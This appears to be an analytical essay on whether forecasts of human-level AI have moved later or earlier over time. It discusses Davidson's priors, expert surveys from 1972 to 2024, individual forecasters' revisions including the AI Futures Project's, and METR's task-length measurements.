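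Symbolic AI resembled the first of these decades. Researchers often discovered a problem only after solving earlier ones. If a robot can't find a cup, for example, they won't learn that it forgets about the spoon inside. Neural networks later shortened the list of problems by avoiding some of them.

A careful forecaster would allow extra time from the start for subproblems nobody has found yet. Finding one then uses up part of that allowance, and the date moves later only if there are more than expected. A forecaster who is surprised by a new obstacle every few years and never allows for more is making an avoidable error.

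Davidson calculated how the number of missing achievements affects the forecast. He assumed that AI required several independent achievements, that each had a 50% chance of success in its first year, and that researchers had pursued all of them since 1956. If one was still missing in 2020, the chance of finishing by 2036 was 20%. With two missing it was 4%, and with three 0.8%. He notes that independence is a strong assumption, because an easy success with one achievement would suggest that the others may be easy too. When he treated the number missing as uncertain, his results stayed within a factor of about two of a model that didn't divide AI into separate achievements, since only one might be left.

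### Davidson's priors for AI

Davidson asked what someone should believe in 2021 if they had gone into isolation in 1956 and learned each year only how much effort had gone into AI research and that nobody had yet built artificial general intelligence (AGI). By AGI he meant programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human and at no greater cost. The cost condition makes this slightly more demanding than human-level AI.

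He began with Laplace's rule of succession. Zabell (1989) gives the standard form: if every possible chance is equally likely beforehand, then after r successes in m trials the probability of success on the next is (r + 1)/(m + 2). Sixty-four years of failure gives 1/66 for 2021 and about 20% for the whole period to 2036. But the same rule would have given AI an even chance of success in its first year and a 91% chance within ten. Davidson thought that far too high for such an ambitious project, so he used a more general formula for the chance in the next year:

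1 / (γ + n/α)

Here 1/γ is the chance in the first year, n is the number of failed years, and α measures how firmly the forecaster holds the first estimate, much as the shape a does in the gamma model. Davidson preferred α between ½ and 1. (At ½, he puts the eventual further wait at twice the time already spent. That figure is the inverse of next year's chance. The median wait is three times the time spent.)

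To choose γ, the chance of success in the first year, Davidson compared AI with other ambitious goals. Eleven successful efforts in science and technology had taken a median of 75 years, though a list of only successes is biased. Changes on the scale of the Industrial Revolution have been very rare. A well-known open conjecture in mathematics has about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved each year. Davidson called these arguments fairly weak and settled on a γ of about 1/300, with a range from 1/1000 to 1/100.

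With a first-year chance of success of 1/300 and α = 1, the median date would have moved from 2255 in 1956 to 2383 by the end of 2020, again two years later for each year without success. Yet the chance of success within the next 16 years would have fallen only from about 5% to 4%, because 64 years of failure are weak evidence for someone who already expected a very long wait. Davidson concluded that the failure so far is a good reason to doubt very short timelines, but that it can't by itself justify a probability below about 5% for success by 2036. People who go lower must have thought AI extremely hard from the start, or must be relying on other evidence.

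### When to start the clock and what to count

A forecaster has to decide which years of failure to count. With a first-year chance of 1/100, Davidson gets an 8.9% chance of success by 2036 if he counts from 1956. Counting from 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to the brain's became affordable, gives 12%. Counting from 1650, when philosophers were beginning to represent rational thought as a system of symbols, gives 3.3%.

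Starting the count in 2000 treats most of symbolic AI's history as irrelevant. That is reasonable if progress depended on better hardware, as Moravec thought, but not if it depended on new ideas, as McCarthy thought. A late start can also hide a lack of progress. In the gamma example, a forecaster in 2015 who counts from 1985 gets a wait of forty years, and one who counts from 2005 gets twenty. Anyone who moves the start date whenever a new method becomes fashionable can keep the wait short indefinitely, so moving it requires an argument that the old failures are weak evidence about the new method.

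Years may also be the wrong unit, since far more people worked on AI in 2020 than in 1960. Davidson preferred to measure the field's growth by the number of published papers, which rose by about 11% a year, while the research workforce in the United States grew by 4.3%. Counting each 1% increase in total research as one attempt raised his central estimate for 2036 from 4% to 8%. Counting increases in the computing power used for the largest AI systems instead raised it to 15%. His overall estimate, which also allowed some chance that AGI is impossible, was 8%, with a range of 1% to 18%.

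The forecast depends heavily on the unit of effort. If each researcher's year of work counted equally, no matter how many came before it, the median wait would be about the time total effort takes to double. At 11% growth, that is between six and seven years, and it would stay the same as long as the growth continued. Davidson rejected this method because it would leave a forecaster as confident as ever after a thousand years of failure. He instead counted percentage increases in effort, which allows for diminishing returns.

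### How much should other evidence count?

In the discussion under *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines*, a reader suspected Davidson of counting the same failures twice. Davidson had given AI a low chance of success in its first year because the goal was "highly ambitious", but perhaps people know it is ambitious only because 65 years of work haven't achieved it. Davidson replied that the description would have fitted in 1956 too, since AGI would automate nearly all labour. He conceded that hindsight might have influenced his range, which would make it too cautious.

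He also gave an example in which a more optimistic starting assumption leads to a lower forecast. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 20% chance that AGI is impossible and uses Laplace's rule for the case in which it is possible. The rule makes success by 2020 so likely that the absence of AGI by then raises the probability that it is impossible above 90%, and the chance of AGI by 2036 drops below 2%. With a first-year chance of 1/100 rather than Laplace's one half, the chance by 2036 is 6.3%.

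A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a visual guide to the model, made the more basic objection that AI research has no clear "first trial", so nobody can sensibly give it a probability, and called the method "useless". In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, the same report now published under the grant-maker's new name, Coefficient Giving, Davidson accepts that research isn't literally a series of trials. He argues that his inputs determine the results and that other reasonable curves would give similar ones. This is a fair defence of the formula, but the results still depend on inputs that he calls highly subjective.

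The most serious limitation is that someone isolated since 1956 wouldn't know what AI can now do, or which tasks it still can't do. Laplace used his rule to calculate the odds that the sun would rise tomorrow after 5,000 years of sunrises, but as Arbital's *Laplace's Rule of Succession* points out, people who understand how the sun works have better grounds for an answer. Davidson gives a more everyday example in the summary that Open Philanthropy published. Nobody would expect a month-old building to stand for only another month, because people know how long buildings last.

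Such evidence can easily outweigh the prior. If somebody observed progress that was ten times as likely with AGI coming by 2036 as without it, Davidson's 8% for that year would rise to 47%, because the odds would go from 8:92 to 80:92. The hard part is justifying the factor of ten. Evidence can also lower the probability. If the state of the field in 2021 was enough to rule out AGI before the end of 2025, Davidson's 8% fell to 4.6%.

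### Can a later date prove bias?

People who look back only at forecasts for unachieved goals leave out the goals that arrived on time. The forecaster who named 1995 in the gamma example gave even odds that the goal would arrive by then, and if it had, the forecast would have needed no revision. By 2015 that forecaster has missed two medians in a row, which would happen a quarter of the time even if every probability was sound, so the misses are weak evidence of bias. Forecasts of many separate goals would provide better evidence, since about half of the goals should arrive by their median dates if the forecasts are unbiased.

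A forecast that keeps human-level AI the same number of years away for decades is in one way harder to defend than one in which the expected wait grows. The forecaster must either have been certain of the yearly chance of success from the start or have seen enough progress to offset each year of failure, and should be able to say which.

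## Have forecasts of human-level AI moved later over time?

AI researchers surveyed in 2016 expected to wait about as long for human-level AI as those surveyed in 1972, or somewhat longer. Forecast dates had therefore moved later by roughly a year for every year that passed. Since about 2020 they have mostly moved earlier, sometimes by more than a year within a few months.

Forecasts can shift over time without anyone changing their mind, because the people who made forecasts in 1965 and in 2005 were mostly different people and often meant different things by human-level AI. The clearest evidence comes from people who revised their own forecasts of the same event, but few have left a record of doing so.

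### What ninety-five public statements show

In 2012 Armstrong and Sotala analyzed 257 predictions about AI that two researchers had collected from the literature since 1950. Only 95 gave a timeline for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year. He took the midpoint of ranges, so Good's range of ten years either side of 1994 became 1994. If a forecaster had dated superhuman AI, or something slightly below human level, he kept that date. Phrases such as "within thirty years" required a judgment, because they give a wait of fifteen years if read as a range and thirty if read as a deadline.

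Armstrong and Sotala expected the forecasts to be poor before they looked at them. Experts tend to judge well when they repeat the same task and soon learn whether they were right, and nobody forecasting human-level AI has had either advantage. The dates were indeed scattered, and experts often disagreed by fifty years.

The most common prediction was that human-level AI would arrive in 16 to 25 years, and 34 of the 95 forecasts fell in that range. This gave some support to the old joke that AI is always twenty years away. Predicting such a wait would suit a forecaster, since it makes the work seem important with little risk of being proved wrong in mid-career. But Armstrong and Sotala called the evidence weak, and forecasters can also have honest reasons for repeating the same prediction.

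They found no support for another popular theory, the Maes–Garreau law, which holds that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. They could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 of the forecasts, and only 12 of those gave a date within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

Fifteen forecasts had failed by 2012. They had placed human-level AI about as far ahead as the other forecasts did, so Armstrong and Sotala suspected that newer forecasts suffered from the same errors. This similarity is hard to interpret because short-range forecasts are overrepresented among the failures, however the forecasters reasoned. A forecast made in 1990, for example, could have failed by 2012 only if it predicted human-level AI within 22 years.

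### The error about experts

The best-known finding of Armstrong and Sotala (2012) was that experts and non-experts made indistinguishable forecasts. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced this to a misread spreadsheet, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed with her. They had read one column as recording whether the forecaster was an expert, but it recorded whether the forecast rested on expert judgment without further explanation. The spreadsheet had no column for forecasters' expertise.

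AI researchers who gave an argument for their date could therefore count as non-experts. Brad Darrach, the journalist who wrote the *Life* article about Shakey, counted as an expert. Good, Moravec and three others appeared in both groups, so the comparison was partly between forecasts by the same people.

Armstrong then recalculated the waits by profession. The table separates researchers who work specifically on AGI from others in AI.

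| Group | 10 to 25 years away | More than 75 years away |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The groups are small, but they clearly differ. Futurists and AGI researchers are the most prone to predicting AI in about twenty years, and people who think AGI is close have more reason to work on it. The correction removes the evidence that experts' knowledge makes no difference to what they predict, but it doesn't show that experts forecast better.

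### Early and late statements compared

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, removed duplicates, survey results and statements that were not about general AI from the same collection, and added some missing forecasts. Muehlhauser used the resulting 65 forecasts in his study. For each one, AI Impacts recorded the year from which the forecaster seemed to think human-level AI was more likely than not.

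In AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, the correlation between the year of a forecast and its wait (the time until the predicted date) is 0.13. A value near zero means that people tended to give similar waits whenever they spoke, so predicted dates moved later by about one year per year (a rate of revision of about 1). If people had kept to the same dates, their waits would have shrunk and the correlation would have been clearly negative. The median predicted date was 2024 for forecasts made before 2000 and 2042 for those made later. However, most of the 65 forecasts were made within twenty years of one another, which left little time for a trend to appear.

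All six forecasts from before 1980 predicted a shorter wait for human-level AI than the collection's median of 30 years. If each forecast had an even chance of falling below the median, all six would do so by luck 1.6% of the time. This is some evidence that predicted waits grew longer after the 1970s, but it depends on six statements, and historians were more likely to preserve bold ones.

AI researchers' forecasts shifted the most. The median predicted date was 1988 for the seven who made forecasts before 2000 and 2051 for the sixteen who made them later. Much of this 63-year difference arises because most of the seven made their forecasts very early. Even if researchers had always predicted that human-level AI was the same number of years away, their predicted dates would have moved decades later.

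Age had almost no relation to the wait, with a correlation of −0.017. This is further evidence against the Maes–Garreau law.

AI Impacts also compared public statements with seven surveys of similar people. About half of the surveys gave later dates, and the typical difference was around a decade. This would be expected if people with exciting views are more likely to publish them. Comparing public statements from one period with surveys from another can therefore create an apparent trend. For example, comparing Simon's 1960 prediction with a 2016 survey will exaggerate how much expected timelines lengthened, and comparing that survey with the essays and interviews of 2026 will exaggerate how much they have shortened since.

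### Surveys from 1972 to 2024

Surveys reduce this problem because the organizers choose whom to ask, although people can still decline to answer. The questions in Michie's 1972 survey and in the larger surveys since 2012 described somewhat different machines.

| Survey | What the machine must do | Median date | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michie, 1972 | Match adult human intelligence | 1992–2022 | 20–50 years |
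| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Do most professions at least as well as a typical person | 2040–2050 | 27–38 years |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | Do every task better and more cheaply than workers | 2061 | 45 years |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | The same | 2059 or 2060 | 37–38 years |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | The same | 2047 | 24 years |

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom polled several groups of AI researchers and got a result typical of its time. *Update on all the AI predictions* (Grace, 2015) found that in then-recent surveys, the date for an even chance of human-level AI fell fairly consistently between 2040 and 2050.

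AI Impacts then surveyed researchers who had recently published at two major machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, asking almost identical questions in 2016 and 2022. The surveys asked about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This is more demanding than human-level AI because the machines also have to be cheaper. Grace (2022), in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, reported that the median date had moved only from 2061 to 2059. The expected wait fell from 45 years to 37, mostly because six years had passed between the surveys.

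In the 2023 survey, the date was 2047. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, puts the change at 13 years, counting from 2060. A missed deadline can't by itself make a forecast earlier, so either the respondents had seen encouraging progress or AI Impacts had reached different people. The first explanation is plausible because the 2022 survey ended in August, three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The second is also plausible because AI Impacts recruited from six publication venues in 2023 instead of two, and the number of respondents rose from 738 to 2,778.

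How these dates were calculated adds to the uncertainty. AI Impacts gave some respondents three probabilities and asked for the years, and gave others three numbers of years and asked for the probabilities. It then fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The 2023 date is based on 1,714 sets of answers, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

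An average of this kind can hide large disagreements. If one researcher gives a 90% chance of success by 2047 and another gives 10%, the average is 50%, so the combined median is 2047 even though neither researcher gives that date a 50% chance. Adamczewski reanalyzed the survey and pointed out that both fitting and averaging the curves require judgment.

The choice of method can affect the median date more than a small trend does. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) gives 2058 as the median date from the 2016 survey, while AI Impacts gives 2061. That three-year difference is larger than the change AI Impacts found between 2016 and 2022, but much smaller than the change in 2023.

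AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 but did not post the results until September 2026. The resulting paper, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, has "sooner than we thought" in its subtitle, which suggests that forecasts did not move later again. The answers were about two years old when they appeared, so they are weak evidence of what researchers expect now.

Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter and revise forecasts, shows a similar movement. In 2020, its users' median forecast for a general AI system was about fifty years away. By the end of 2024, it was the early 2030s. The definition includes a robotic test, assembling a model car from instructions, so a machine could do essentially all intellectual work and still not qualify. The users also change over time, so newcomers with shorter timelines could move the median earlier even if nobody revised a forecast.

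### Why did "every task" and "every occupation" give such different dates?

In the same 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked some respondents when machines would be able to perform every occupation, rather than every task, better and more cheaply than human workers. The median date was 2116, 69 years later than the median for every task. That gap is larger than the shift in the survey median between 1972 and 2023, which was 25 to 55 years.

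The forecasts for tasks and for occupations are hard to reconcile. Occupations seem to consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task should also be able to do every occupation. If anything, the date for occupations should be earlier, since some tasks may not belong to any occupation.

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), who ran the survey, did not know what caused the difference. They noted that people disagree about how tasks relate to occupations. A respondent might think, for instance, that a machine could do each thing a head teacher does and still be unable to run a school. The two questions also appeared in different contexts. Respondents considered several particular occupations, including one they expected to be among the last automated, before they estimated when all occupations would be automated. This probably drew their attention to the hardest cases. Respondents asked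 about "every task" may have thought mostly of ordinary tasks.

The answers about occupations don't show a steady trend either. According to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the median respondent in 2016 expected full automation to take 100 years, or until 2116. The combined date was 2164 in 2022 and 2116 again in 2023. The comparison is rough because the 2016 figure is a median answer rather than an average of curves. Still, respondents who considered occupations may have expected full automation no sooner in 2023 than in 2016, while those who considered tasks gave a date 14 years earlier.

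### People who revised their own forecasts

In 1959 Good predicted a useful artificial brain for 1979. His date moved slightly earlier, to 1978, in 1962, and then to 1994 in 1970. It therefore moved later by two years per year between 1962 and 1970, but by only about 1.4 years per year (15 years in 11) if measured from 1959.

He also changed the event he was predicting. The 1962 forecast was for a machine that could design a better one, while the 1970 forecast was for an ultraintelligent machine, which might come later. If he had allowed five years between the two, his forecast for the same event would have moved later by 11 years after 1962, again a rate of about 1.4. He probably allowed less, because he expected explosive progress once machines could design their successors. So he did become less optimistic, but the rate of exactly 2 depends partly on which statements we compare.

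The table compares Good with four others. Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, and Eli Lifland belong to the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group that has published a history of their estimates.

| Forecaster | Earlier forecast | Later forecast | Rate of revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1978 (made in 1962) | 1994 (made in 1970) | 2 |
| Minsky | About 1995 (1967) | About 2084 (1984) | About 5 |
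| Moravec | About 2038 (1988) | 2040 (1995) | About 0.3 |
| Kokotajlo | About 2070 (2018) | December 2030 (January 2026) | About −5 |
| Lifland | About 2060 (2021) | January 2035 (January 2026) | About −5.5 |

Minsky's figures are the least certain because both of his remarks were loose, but he clearly came to expect a much longer wait, as did Schank. McCarthy repeated his range of five to 500 years throughout the 1970s, so the dates at both ends moved one year later each year. Moravec barely changed his date, which he based on a hardware trend that continued.

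Kokotajlo's starting point is also uncertain. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* explains that in 2018 he gave a 30% chance of machines matching people by 2040, which might imply a median of about 2070. By November 2020 he gave a 50% chance of the world passing a point of no return by 2030. In late 2022, around the time he joined OpenAI, his median fell to 2027.

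Lifland began with later dates because he assumed that people who worked on AI were biased toward short timelines. In July 2022 he moved his median from 2060 to 2050, after language models did much better than he had expected on tests of mathematics and general knowledge. By January 2024 his median was 2038, probably because of faster progress such as GPT-4. Later that year he moved it to 2035, and he thought this was partly because he had been spending time with people who had shorter timelines. This suggests that a forecast can change without new evidence about AI, although those people may also have had good arguments.

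### The AI Futures Project's dates, out and back

In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superhuman in 2027. They described 2027 as their most likely year. Readers often took it for their median, but the two can differ by several years. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, with the other 45% spread over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2029, when the cumulative probability passes 50%.

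In April 2025, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was 2028, and Lifland's was 2031. Nine months later, their medians were December 2030 and January 2035. The *Guardian* reported that a leading expert had delayed the timeline for AI's "possible destruction of humanity". The AI Futures Project objected that several newspapers had compared the old most likely year with new medians, which made the delay look larger than it was. The medians had still moved later by about two and a half years for Kokotajlo and three and a half for Lifland, which is more than three and more than four years of delay per calendar year.

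Kokotajlo's main explanation for his change was that events were going somewhat more slowly than in the scenario. Lifland's change came partly from improvements to the group's calculations, which can move a forecast even without evidence of slower AI progress. He moved his date in July 2025 after corrections to the group's forecasting model, and again in November because of early results from a new model.

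The dates turned around in 2026. The group also began to emphasize milestones that come before full human-level AI:

- **Automated Coder:** an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.
- **Superhuman AI Researcher:** an AI company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than have the world's best human team without AI.
- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI:** AI is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group uses this as its definition of AGI. It is a higher bar than human-level AI.

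| Forecast made in | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | AGI | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, gave several reasons for the move in April. One was a measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, of how long a coding task AI can complete, based on the time a skilled person would need. Kokotajlo had thought that this length was doubling every five and a half months, and he shortened his estimate to four. He had also required an Automated Coder to succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take a person three years, but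 one of Anthropic's models impressed him so much that he reduced this to one year. His revision therefore reflected both faster progress and a new opinion about how much progress was needed.

By August the group preferred a simpler method, based on how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, used these steps, shown here with Kokotajlo's figures:

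1. AI currently makes the programmers twice as fast. The gain over working without AI is 2 − 1 = 1.
2. The gain doubles every five months.
3. An Automated Coder would correspond to programmers working 20 times as fast, a gain of 19.
4. Getting from 1 to 19 takes about four and a quarter doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026 gives May 2028.

The answer depends heavily on the doubling time. If it is three and a half months, as Anthropic's surveys of its own staff suggested, the same calculation gives late 2027. Kokotajlo suspected that the staff overestimated how much AI helped them. The authors also remained very uncertain. Lifland's median for an Automated Coder was January 2030, but he gave a 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070.

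In November METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI had caused around 80% of the increase. The AI Futures Project took this to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the project's model, Kokotajlo's, had implied less than a 4% chance of such a speedup by that date.

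Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) therefore reran the model in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, keeping only the simulated futures that matched the 1.7. Half of these reached a Superhuman AI Researcher by February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. All the authors now considered 2027 likely for this milestone. Their estimates of the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%.

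METR's estimate was the largest influence on the new dates, but METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. If it were 1.3 and AI still accounted for 80% of the increase, AI would be speeding up progress by only about a quarter. The authors also warned that they had published quickly and might have made modeling errors, though they thought these were very unlikely to overturn their main conclusions.

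The scenario's 2027 date was for AGI, while the new 2027 date is for a Superhuman AI Researcher, which would normally come first. The fairest comparison uses forecasts of Top-Expert-Dominating AI. Lifland's median for this was 2031 in April 2025, and by November 2026 he gave it at least a 35% chance of arriving before 2028. By then he probably expected faster progress than when the group published the scenario. Kokotajlo's median was already 2028 in April 2025, so his forecast may have changed little since then.

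The November dates also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development substantially. The group wants such a slowdown, including an industry-wide pause. If governments or companies agreed to one and the milestone arrived in 2032, the forecast would not have failed, because its condition would not have been met. Anyone who thinks a slowdown is likely should expect a later date than the group gives.

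### Is the lengthening systematic?

Survey forecasts of human-level AI have not moved steadily later. The median forecast moved 39 to 69 years later between 1972 and 2016, or about 0.9 to 1.6 years per calendar year. It then moved 14 years earlier between 2016 and 2023, or 2 years per calendar year.

Even the earlier shift toward later dates is weak evidence that forecasters were biased, because researchers in 2016 gave roughly the forecasts that the 1972 respondents would have given if they had updated sensibly on 44 years without human-level AI.

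Different definitions explain part of the shift to later dates. Müller and Bostrom's median was between 2040 and 2050, for a machine that could do most professions as well as a typical person. Only three or four years later, AI Impacts got 2061, for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. We would expect a later date for the harder goal, so the two results don't show that researchers pushed their forecasts back by three or more years for each year that passed. Grace had found that definitions varied in public statements too. Some people meant a nearly perfect replica of a human being, others meant software that could do a job more cheaply, some required consciousness, and a few required the ability to write poetry.

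The choice of respondents can matter as much. In a 2019 survey, *Forecasting AI Progress* compared newly contacted researchers with people who had already answered in 2016. The new respondents gave 2060 as the date for human-level AI, while the earlier group moved its date from 2062 to 2076. Depending on which group was contacted, the survey would have found either no trend since 2016 or a 14-year delay.

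The earlier group is the best evidence that a sample of researchers, rather than one or two famous people, moved their date later. Their date moved 14 years later in three years, or nearly five years per year. But the organizers had changed the definition, which may have made the date later, and according to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), much of the 2019 data is not directly comparable with the 2022 data. However, the new respondents answered the same reworded question and gave almost the same date as the full sample had in 2016. So some of the earlier group probably did become less optimistic, while language models were already improving.

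Individual forecasters have moved their dates both later and earlier, mostly in response to developments in AI. Minsky and Schank predicted longer waits after symbolic AI had run into repeated obstacles. Kokotajlo and Lifland predicted much shorter ones after 2020, when language models learned to do things that had seemed far off. Their dates moved later in 2025 and earlier again in 2026. This fits the idea that forecasts lengthen when researchers discover problems faster than they solve them and shorten when the reverse is true, but not a rule that the date always moves later. But these are a few people who chose to publish their forecasts, and many others may have changed their minds without leaving a record.

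The agreement among forecasters in late 2026 is also weaker evidence than their number suggests. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) collected revisions by several people besides the AI Futures Project, including the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who now expected superintelligence by 2030, but noted that there were many sceptics. Most of the revisions followed METR's report, so if METR has overestimated the speedup, several forecasters will have made the same mistake. They also relied on other evidence, though. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) had already found that most forecasts of the previous 18 months were too slow.

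## How far does the record of the 1980s apply to forecasts made now?

The record of the 1980s is a good reason to distrust confident experts, but it doesn't show whether a forecast made in 2026 is too early or too late. Forecasters can now measure several trends and check part of their reasoning within months, which hardly anyone could do in 1984. Most of the short-range forecasts scored since 2025 underestimated the pace of progress. But the tasks that are easiest to measure still leave out much of what makes intellectual work hard, as chess did.

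### The argument from past failure

The argument is strongest if it starts from the forecasts of 1957 to 1970 and drops the mistaken claim about the 1980s. Simon and Minsky knew far more about AI than most of their critics did, and they still predicted machines that didn't come. They also had a field to promote and laboratories to pay for. Many of the people who now predict the earliest dates for human-level AI run or work for companies that need investors, so they have similar expertise and a much larger financial stake. They can reply that the method works this time, as the promoters of expert systems also believed.

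The Australian economist John Quiggin (2026) wrote in *The Singularity has been postponed* that superhuman AI, like fusion power, is "20 years away". He published this in October alongside his 2005 review of a book by Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who expected computers to overtake human reasoning within a few decades. Quiggin thought nearly all the claims people were making in 2026 had already appeared in the book. But Kurzweil's few decades haven't ended, so the repetition alone doesn't count against his forecast. Quiggin's review also argued that fast progress in computing had left much of life unchanged. For example, the average American was spending more time in the car than a generation earlier. This is a good reason to doubt that human-level AI would quickly transform the economy, but a weaker one to doubt that anyone will build it.

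Mueller (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, places fears about AI in a long series of failed alarms, including a political scientist's 1979 warning that the world was moving toward nuclear war. That warning was about how people would use existing weapons, so its failure is weak evidence about when somebody will build a new machine. Pitcher (2026), in *AI alarmism is all too human*, claims that whenever AI drops out of the news, someone from the industry warns that it will kill everyone, because "it pays them to have the scare stories out there".

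### What lists of failed predictions leave out

Several websites now make the argument by listing failed predictions. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) begins with Simon and Newell's prediction of a computer chess champion and includes the *Life* quotation that Minsky denied. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* names 23 people whose deadlines had passed by August 2026, and all but one of them predicted too early a date.

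The result is lopsided mostly because the list records missed deadlines. If someone predicts an event for 2054 and it happens in 2026, no deadline passes unmet. The list will therefore consist almost entirely of optimistic forecasts, even if pessimistic ones are just as common. Keenable acknowledges that its list is a curated sample, not a census.

A fairer test is to take all the forecasts from one survey and see which came true. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* did this for AI Impacts' 2016 survey of AI researchers, which asked about many narrow milestones, such as writing a high school history essay. The researchers had placed six milestones too early and six too late. The only result outside their 90% range was that AI had not yet beaten people at the video game Angry Birds. Twelve milestones is a small sample, but it shows no general tendency to predict progress too early.

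A single story can also support the opposite conclusion. In 1901, Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, but they flew in 1903.

Even if every past forecast of human-level AI had failed, that would be weaker evidence against new forecasts than people often assume. If researchers always announced human-level AI within ten years, whether or not it was coming, another such announcement would not be evidence either way. Someone who gave the goal a 20% chance before hearing it should still give it 20%. They should lower that figure only if researchers made the announcement more often when the goal was far away. Researchers have not always made it, however. In 1984, Minsky spoke of a hundred years of hard work, so the short timelines forecast in 2026 are a change from the 1980s.

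Some former sceptics have changed their minds because of the recent record. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews writes that he misjudged the subject in 2015, when he would have dismissed a prediction of 30% annual economic growth outright. He still doesn't think such growth is the most likely outcome, but he now takes the people who predict it much more seriously.

### Breadth of ability

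The largest difference from the 1980s is in breadth. The expert system R1 configured VAX computers, and its builders would have had to start again with new rules to make it advise a doctor. A single language model can now write software, prove theorems and discuss a medical case. Since breadth separates human-level AI from a narrow product, current progress is relevant to forecasts of human-level AI in a way that the success of expert systems was not.

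A model can attempt many kinds of work and still do much of it badly. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six recent models tasks from the daily work of the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard the group expects of its employees, including the two models that lead its capabilities index. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt.

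Another gap is that AI can't yet learn "on the run", according to experts cited in *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (University of Sydney, 2026). A new employee can usually avoid repeating a mistake once a colleague points it out. MYCIN couldn't do this either, so someone had to write it a new rule.

### METR's measure of task length

Moravec's trend measured hardware, while METR tracks what the programs themselves can do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

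1. Skilled people attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The time they need is the measure of a task's difficulty.
2. An AI agent attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that gives the agent's chance of success at each task length.
4. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the agent's 50% time horizon.

For instance, suppose an agent succeeds at 80% of the tasks that take people half an hour, 50% of those that take two hours, and 20% of those that take eight. Its 50% time horizon is two hours and its 80% time horizon is half an hour. Both figures measure how long the tasks take people, and agents usually finish several times faster.

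A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean the agent can replace an employee for two hours. METR's testers had never seen the projects, so they worked more slowly than someone familiar with the projects would. The tasks are self-contained and a computer can score the answers, while most jobs involve other people and unclear goals.

The length of tasks that AI models can finish has grown quickly. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. METR added much longer tasks in November 2026 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). By then, the best models could finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and the length was doubling roughly every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human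 Work* (Faisal, 2026).

Statisticians have found the growth rate of METR's time horizons more trustworthy than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human completion times and found that the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. But if METR's testers were consistently fast or slow for their profession, the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that multiplying task length by the same factor doesn't always add the same difficulty. Two-minute and thirty-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI, so going from three minutes to thirty is much easier than going from thirty minutes to five hours.

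In a rough extrapolation, the doubling time matters more than the starting horizon. If the horizon is now 40 hours, and an AI able to replace human researchers would need one of 2,000 hours, about a work year, the horizon has to grow by a factor of 50, or 5.6 doublings. That would take 20 months if it doubles every 3.6 months, or more than three years at the older pace of seven months. If the starting horizon is wrong by a factor of 2.3, the faster date moves by only about four months, much as errors in Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power hardly changed his date.

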